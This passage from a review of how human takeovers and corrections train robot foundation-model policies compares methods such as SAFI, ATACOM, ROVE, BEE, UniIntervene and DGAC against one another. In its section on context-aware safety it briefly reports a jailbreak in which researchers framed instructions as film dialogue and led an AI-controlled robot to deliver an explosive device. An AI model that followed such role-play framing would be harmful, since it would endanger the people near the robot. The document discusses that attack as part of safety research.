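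Their method, SAFI, gives the policy something else to do. It works as follows:

1. The researchers check, with a scripted command, that holding still is a safe response in the task.
2. For every moment in the demonstrations of the prohibited task, the computer replaces the recorded arm motion with no motion and keeps the gripper command from the start of the action chunk.
3. The policy trains to reproduce these holding actions and, with equal weight, the original actions for permitted tasks.

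The table gives results after the retrained policy took over, averaged over three sets of tasks. Incidents are events such as dropping an object.

| Policy | Completed the prohibited task | Physical incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained away from the demonstrated actions (gradient ascent) | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Negative preference training, with permitted tasks | 31.9% | 19.9% |
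| Trained to return to a home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Training a policy to avoid an action without showing it a replacement made incidents more common. This is one reason to prefer corrections to emergency stops alone, since a correction demonstrates a safe alternative. It is also a reason for caution with methods that mainly penalise the actions before a takeover.

The SAFI study contains no human corrections, because the computer scripted all the alternatives during training and a policy performed the takeovers. The study used one VLA in simulation, with one training run for each setting. With 40 test episodes per task, a task with no recorded incidents could still have a true incident rate of several per cent. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that holding still is the wrong response if the robot is pressing on someone or the object is slipping.

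#### Human ratings of recorded behaviour

Poole and Lee (2026) used real human feedback in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*. They adapted tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments that record safety violations, and used those records only for testing. In the navigation task, people demonstrated reaching a goal by a hazard-free path. A person then watched replays of 50 poor demonstrations and marked behaviour as good or bad. The computer applied each mark to the preceding 600 milliseconds to allow for reaction time.

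The method, called FMR, adds a term to the loss of any imitation method:

L(π) = L_imitation(π) + α E[ log τ(s, a) ]

The average is over the actions the policy would choose, and α sets the strength of the feedback. The factor τ is 1 for an action without feedback and 10 for an action the person marked as bad. If the person marked an action as good, τ is 10 for every other action. A policy that gives a bad action a probability of 40% gets a penalty of 0.4 × log 10, or 0.92. Reducing the probability to 10% lowers the penalty to 0.23.

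Poole and Lee measured the share of steps that violated a safety rule. With the best-performing imitation method, using human ratings reduced this share by up to 92% on a path through the middle of the area and up to 67% on a path along the edges. The paper's headline result, a 98% reduction, comes from a simulated swimmer with a speed limit, where a program generated the feedback from the recorded violations.

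This is direct evidence that human judgements can reduce safety violations. But the ratings came after the event, so the study doesn't test whether people can intervene in time. The policy also couldn't sense the hazards. It learned to prefer a route that happened to avoid them, so it would become unsafe again if the hazards were moved onto that route. The benefit also depended on the amount of feedback. When only 20% of the poor navigation demonstrations had ratings, the policy did little better than one trained without ratings.

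### Safeguards at run time

All these methods change how likely a policy is to do something dangerous, but none can rule it out. A run-time safeguard checks or changes each command before the robot executes it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list such protections already used on conventional robots: speed and torque limits, virtual fences, collision sensors and emergency stops. They consider an emergency stop sufficient in a closed site such as a factory, where it ends the incident. In a home or café, people are still next to the robot after it stops, and someone has to deal with whatever it was holding or has spilled.

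Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, placed a safety layer called ATACOM between a robot foundation model and the motors. The developer writes each limit as a function g(s) that must not exceed zero, such as the height of the table minus the height of the gripper. The layer converts the policy's action a into

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s) a

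The matrix B(s) reshapes the action to keep it from carrying the robot across a limit. If the gripper is moving sideways and down just above the table, the layer removes the dangerous part of the downward motion and keeps as much of the sideways motion as it can. The term a_drift compensates for changes that happen regardless of the action, and a_err pushes the robot back if a disturbance has already taken it over the limit. The layer can run faster than the policy. On the real arm, it updated 60 times a second, while π0 supplied 15 actions a second.

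Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 300 teleoperated demonstrations that showed only safe behaviour. The policy still often hit the table while picking up fruit and knocked over obstacles in harder tasks. With the safety layer, every trajectory stayed within the limits. Success rose slightly in the easiest task, where the robot no longer knocked its gripper out of position against the table, and fell somewhat in the other two. Average completion time rose from 23 to 25 seconds. In simulated air hockey, another foundation model heavily violated its limits after learning from safe demonstrations, and the layer prevented this too.

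These results count against the idea that enough safe examples, including corrections, will make a policy reliably safe. But ATACOM's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot's motion and on knowing the limits in advance. In the experiments, the researchers drew the boxes around obstacles themselves, and the safety layer needed several depth cameras to locate the obstacles. The layer protects against contact and breaches of stated limits, so it can't protect a hand under a kettle unless someone has specified where the hand is and that hot water must not reach it.

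A run-time safety filter that diverts the arm can leave it somewhere the demonstrations never went, which is another form of covariate shift. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on more varied demonstrations so that the policies could continue after a filter intervened. On real robots, up to 90% of attempts were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for the original policies. Corrections seem well suited to this kind of training, because an operator can take over from where the filter left the arm. This remains to be tested, since Huang and colleagues used full demonstrations.

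### The case for context-aware safety

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that robots controlled by foundation models need several layers of protection that take context into account. A chatbot can refuse nearly every request for bomb-making instructions, but a robot can't have a fixed rule against pouring hot water. It has to recognise when something in the room makes an ordinary request dangerous.

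People can also deliberately deceive such a robot. Penn GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the university's summary of the paper, describes how researchers persuaded an AI-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by phrasing the instructions as film dialogue. An operator who corrects mistakes during normal work is unlikely to produce training data that covers such an attack.

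Robey and colleagues propose protection at three levels: explicit rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and training data that includes information about what is safe and when. Human corrections could supply some of this training data if operators recorded why they took over as well as the movement itself. A note such as "the cup was hot" would help to distinguish a correction made for safety from one made to improve the grasp, which is impossible from the joint positions alone.

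Their paper makes an argument but does not test a complete system. The refusal training in HazardArena supports the part about data, and ATACOM supports the part about checks for hazards that a developer can describe geometrically. The layers add more protection when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss 10% of hazards independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But if they rely on the same camera and a child's hand is hidden behind the kettle, all three miss the hand.

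## Limits of the human operator as teacher

### Clumsy takeovers on humanoid robots

A humanoid with multi-fingered hands is much harder to take over than an arm with a simple gripper. In *ROVE*, a takeover needs two people. A supervisor watches the robot and pauses it when a failure seems close. A motion-capture operator with a VR headset copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before the supervisor switches control. The match is never perfect, and the operator feels little of what the robot's hands are touching. Even skilled operators often begin by hesitating, pulling a hand back or getting used to the robot's position.

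The researchers split each rescued attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. The reward subtracts 1 point per step and 500 for a failure, much as in RECAP, but it also subtracts 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. The robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation therefore count as if they had led to a failure, while the recovery counts as ordinary progress.

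*ROVE*'s value function also differs from RECAP's. If operators are usually slow after a takeover, a value function based on averages gives their slow actions an advantage of about zero. *ROVE* instead penalises underestimates more than overestimates, as IQL does. Suppose half of the recorded recoveries from some situation take 100 steps and the other half take 500. The average value is −300. If underestimates count nine times as much, the value is −140, which is close to that of a quick recovery. Actions that make only average progress then get a negative advantage.

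Because this value function scores situations rather than actions, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The policy then trains with advantage labels, where the best 30% of action chunks count as positive. Unlike in RECAP, human corrections are not automatically labeled positive.

Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster (30 trials). HG-DAgger, which copied every human action from the same kind of takeover, ended up worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated.

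It is less clear whether the penalty's exact position matters. When the researchers moved it from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover, keeping the 50-step horizon, success fell from 65% to 50%. That is three fewer successes in 20 trials, which could be due to chance. The default version reached 80% with a 16-step horizon.

### Corrections that are only partly consistent

An operator's corrections can be reliable in one joint and erratic in another. In *BEE*, operators corrected a two-armed robot that was plugging in a phone charger. The spread of their corrections was about three times as large in the corrected arm's most variable joint as in its most consistent one.

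The method builds on RL Token, in which a frozen VLA proposes an action chunk and a small policy edits it. During a takeover, RL Token stores the person's action in place of the VLA's proposal. BEE stores both and trains a correction model on the difference. For each number in the chunk, this model predicts the average change μᵢ a person would make and the spread σᵢ of such changes. The edited action a should then satisfy

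(1/D) Σ ( (aᵢ − ãᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ )² ≤ ε

where ã is the VLA's proposal, D is how many numbers the chunk contains, and ε is a fixed limit. Suppose the spread is 0.01 radians in one joint and 0.03 in another. A departure of 0.03 radians from the predicted correction adds 9 to the sum in the first joint and only 1 in the second. Within the limit, the policy follows the critic, with a mild pull towards the VLA's proposal. It therefore stays close to the operator where corrections agree and has more freedom to improve on them where they vary.

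Every method received the same amount of robot data for each task. The table shows success rates in 60 trials and the share of training steps under human control.

| Task | VLA alone | RL Token | BEE | Human control, RL Token | Human control, BEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plugging in a charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack package | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
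| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

RL Token reached 97% on the charger with about three times as much data, so BEE's advantage there is mostly faster learning. The evidence for weighting each joint separately comes mainly from the snack package, where success fell sharply when the researchers used a single limit for all joints instead. Success on the charger stayed the same after that change.

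An operator can also be consistently wrong. If they always tilt the charger the same wrong way, the predicted spread is small and the constraint holds the policy close to the mistake. *ROVE* evaluates corrections by their outcomes, so it is more likely to detect such a habit if the habit slows the task or causes failures. The BEE experiments don't show how the correction model would handle several operators with different habits.

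### The cost of labour and computing

Good corrections still take hours of an expert's time. Each round of RECAP's box task included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 supervised ones. If every attempt had lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the tests, a round would have taken 160 robot-hours, and an expert would have had to be ready to take over during 60 of them. Many attempts were probably shorter, but this estimate leaves out the time needed to reset the boxes and mark the results.

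Shorter tasks take much less robot time. Amin and colleagues collected 300 uncorrected T-shirt attempts in each round, with a limit of 200 seconds per attempt. These attempts took at most 17 robot-hours per round, or a little over four hours on each of four robots.

RECAP uses an average of about 200 processor-hours per round, which would take roughly a day on a machine with eight H100 processors. This computing is easier to schedule than operators' time because it can run overnight without them. For a long task such as box assembly, the time people spend with the robots is therefore likely to be the tighter limit.

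### Robots that ask for help

In HG-DAgger, Sirius and HIL-SERL, a person has to watch each robot to know when to take over. A robot that asks for help could free that person for other work. With ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. The method treats a situation as unfamiliar when several copies of the policy disagree, and as risky when a learned estimate of the chance of success is low. The developer chooses how often the robot may ask, and the method sets its thresholds accordingly.

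When people supervise several robots, two may need help at the same time. Fleet-DAgger, a later family of methods, ranks the robots by priority and assigns the available people to those at the top. The priority can depend on how uncertain a robot is, how likely it is to fail, or whether it has already broken a constraint.

A more recent approach hands many of the rescues to another network. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes such a system, which extends HIL-SERL. It estimates progress V, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and computes a risk score from the last K steps:

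risk = (1 − V) Σ γᵢ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the progress made in one step, ε is the expected progress, and γᵢ gives older steps less weight. Suppose the robot should gain 0.01 per step but makes no progress for ten steps. Without the age weights, the score is 0.07 if V is 0.3 and 0.01 if V is 0.9. A brief setback has little effect, while a long stall triggers a rescue. Human supervisors in experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues also seemed to react to long stalls.

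Once the score is high enough, UniIntervene searches its memory for a similar situation in which an earlier rescue led to good progress. It uses a later state from that attempt as the goal, and a separate policy moves the robot towards it. A person can still take over if this fails.

Across five tasks on a real arm, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under ordinary HIL-SERL, a reported reduction of 57%. The average success rate was 88% versus 81% for HIL-SERL, but with 100 trials per method, this difference could be due to chance. The paper's "8.6%" improvement is the same 7-percentage-point difference relative to 81%.

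The saving is real, but the 14.6% doesn't include the hours people spent performing the earlier rescues in the memory. The recovery policy is also less reliable for failures that the memory doesn't cover. The researchers say that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, where a delay does the most harm.

#### What an intervention rate leaves out

If a robot needs help 14.6% of the time, one operator could in theory serve almost seven, but their requests can overlap. If six robots each need help at this rate, independently, two or more need it at once about 21% of the time. With three robots, this falls to 6%. Serving almost seven would also require each robot to ask for help reliably, so that nobody has to watch it in between, and the operator to switch between robots instantly.

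An operator who responds to an alert must first work out what the robot was doing before it got stuck, while one who has been watching already knows. Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The study tested divided attention but not fatigue over a working day.

Operator fatigue could affect the training data, because a tired supervisor may take over later, and late takeovers change what a policy learns. The results for RECAP, BEE and UniIntervene count attempts or steps under human control. These counts can't show whether corrections got worse after several hours, so they are a poor basis for deciding how many robots one person can supervise for a whole shift.

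### Whether a lesson transfers and lasts

A few corrections can be enough to fix a specific mistake. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview recorded in 2025, Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence describes an espresso robot that pressed down the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. After 30 to 50 episodes of human corrections, it pressed much more gently. Springenberg said this did not make the robot better at folding boxes. The same procedure can fix a problem with boxes, but people have to supply new corrections. He expects some transfer between tasks with similar motions as data grows.

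New training can also erase old skills. When Xia and colleagues trained their policy by behavior cloning on data from altered scenes, it got worse in the original ones. RECAP reduces this risk by restarting from the pretrained model in every round and training a separate policy for each task. A box-folding policy then doesn't need to retain the ability to make coffee, but it also doesn't benefit from the coffee corrections. Springenberg hopes to add the data from all these tasks to pretraining so that later models can learn from it.

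#### Turning a correction into a rule

Instead of training the policy on the corrective movements, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to recover the reason for them. The operator takes over and also describes the problem in words. For example, the mug should stay clear of the coffee machine on its way to the tray. The system then works as follows:

1. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects, and the computer represents each one as a set of points in three dimensions.
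2. The model writes a short program that calculates a cost from those points. A gate determines when the rule applies, such as when the mug is near the tray.
3. The computer checks that the cost was higher just before the takeover than during the correction. If it wasn't, the model revises the program.
4. When the robot works alone and the cost exceeds a threshold, the VLA proposes several action chunks. The computer predicts how each would move the points and picks the chunk with the lowest cost.

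Suppose the rule requires 5 centimetres of clearance and three proposed action chunks would leave 1, 3 and 6 centimetres. Their shortfalls are 4, 2 and 0, so the robot executes the third. The rule can also apply in a different kitchen, because it concerns the distance between two objects and the computer can find the same objects there. The VLA's weights never change, so this kind of correction can't erase an older skill.

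In simulation, Bahety and colleagues collected five to eight corrections for each of three kitchen tasks. Fine-tuning on these corrections with a version of HG-DAgger helped when the robot started from the same state as in the corrections, but not when the objects or the scene changed. The rules worked in both cases. On a real arm, with three to six corrections per task, the rules let the robot complete 61.0% of task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. With new object positions in a familiar scene, however, the improvement over the uncorrected VLA was not statistically significant.

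In another test, the researchers used one correction to write a rule for keeping the mug away from a steam handle. An operator then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the rule prevented a collision every time. With only ten trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%.

Two features of the experiments weaken the comparison with fine-tuning. Five to eight corrections are very few for retraining a large network, and the simulated robot predicted the results of its actions using the simulator's own physics, whereas a real robot has to rely on rougher predictions. In a separate mug test, the rules reached 84% success with eight corrections, against 28% for HG-DAgger, but the paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had the same number of corrections or three times as many.

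The rules also can't express every lesson. They describe positions and distances but not contact forces, so they couldn't have made the espresso robot press more gently. And if none of the VLA's proposals is good, picking the best one won't help.

### Training in simulation instead

Some researchers expect human correction to be a passing stage. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder compares robots with language models, which first learned by imitating text and then improved through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Vedder writes that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without task-specific training. The essay calls it "prima facie untenable" for people to correct a model on every new task until it is reliable. Vedder is confident that the winning method will build conventional simulations from real scenes, train policies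 in them by reinforcement learning and transfer those policies to real robots.

Training in a simulator would remove much of the labour described above. A simulator can reset the scene, determine whether the task succeeded, let the robot fail without breaking anything, and run many attempts at once.

The analogy is weakest when robots handle objects. A computer can check a mathematical answer exactly, while a simulation of cloth or cardboard only approximates the real material. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Karol Hausman, also of Physical Intelligence, argues that this is why simulation had worked much better for walking than for manipulation. To simulate walking, a developer mainly has to model the robot's own body, and only once, whereas manipulation also requires modeling every object the robot might handle and how it reacts.

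Springenberg gives an example from the box task, where a new shipment of flat cardboard sheets had poor perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot sometimes put two on the table. A simulation with neatly separated sheets would never have produced this problem. The team found it during normal work on the real robot, which learned through training to separate the sheets and move the second one back.

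Another argument for real practice is scale. Sergey Levine, one of RECAP's developers, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are competent enough to be useful, they can collect experience at work and improve from it. Hausman expects this data to eventually exceed everything collected before deployment, and to pay for itself because the robots earn money while collecting it.

Neither side has settled the matter with a direct comparison. RECAP's reinforcement learning was done entirely on real robots, so its results don't show that simulation would have done worse, and Physical Intelligence's plans depend on data from deployed robots. The stuck cardboard is also a weaker objection to simulation than it first appears, because once a real robot has encountered it, a developer can add sticky sheets to the simulation. This fits Vedder's proposal to start from real scenes. Real work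 seems hard to replace as a way of discovering such problems, but that doesn't establish whether people must then correct them by hand.

### Automatic repair of failures

*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real robot but replaces the human correction. Its method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), first trains three networks on about one million samples of human video. One is the policy, one predicts how an action will change the scene, and one estimates progress. The prediction and progress networks then train on about 400 attempts that a robot made by itself in three hours.

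After a failed attempt, DGAC looks for a better action at each recorded moment:

1. It finds a moment from a successful attempt with similar estimated progress and a similar image. If nothing is close enough, it skips the failed moment.
2. The policy generates several new action chunks by flow matching. Each one blends the direction predicted for the failed situation with the direction predicted for the successful one, in a different proportion.
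3. The second network predicts the result of each chunk, and the third estimates how much progress it would bring.
4. The chunk with the best predicted result replaces the original action in the training data.

The policy then trains with advantage labels, as in RECAP. Across seven tasks on two robots, average success rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks with a mobile robot, it rose from 41% to 76% after one round of 20 attempts per task and to 85% after a second round. A version of RECAP without human corrections reached 61%.

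The researchers also tested the repairs directly by putting the robot back into 30 failed situations and letting it execute one repaired chunk before the original policy continued. The robot recovered 19 times with the highest-ranked chunk, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. The ranking also matters for training. Policies trained on randomly chosen, middle-ranked or lowest-ranked chunks succeeded 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 63% for a policy trained without any repairs, so bad corrections can be worse than none, as with the hesitant takeovers on humanoids.

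DGAC works best when the robot has almost succeeded. Chen and colleagues sorted 37 failed attempts by how far the robot had strayed when the mistake began:

| Type of failure | Attempts | Attempts that supplied repairs | Share of moments used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small deviation | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Large deviation | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Task no longer possible | 8 | 3 | 18% |

In the last group, no action could have completed the task, so those repairs were misleading training examples. They made up about 7% of all repairs used.

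DGAC removed only the human takeovers. People still recorded 25 demonstrations for each task, reset the scenes and marked the results. The comparison with RECAP also left out human corrections, so it doesn't establish that automatic repairs are as good as a person's. For small mistakes they may well be good enough, and they require far less human effort. Repairing a large deviation requires a successful example, and if the robot has never succeeded from a similar situation, a human takeover can supply the first one.
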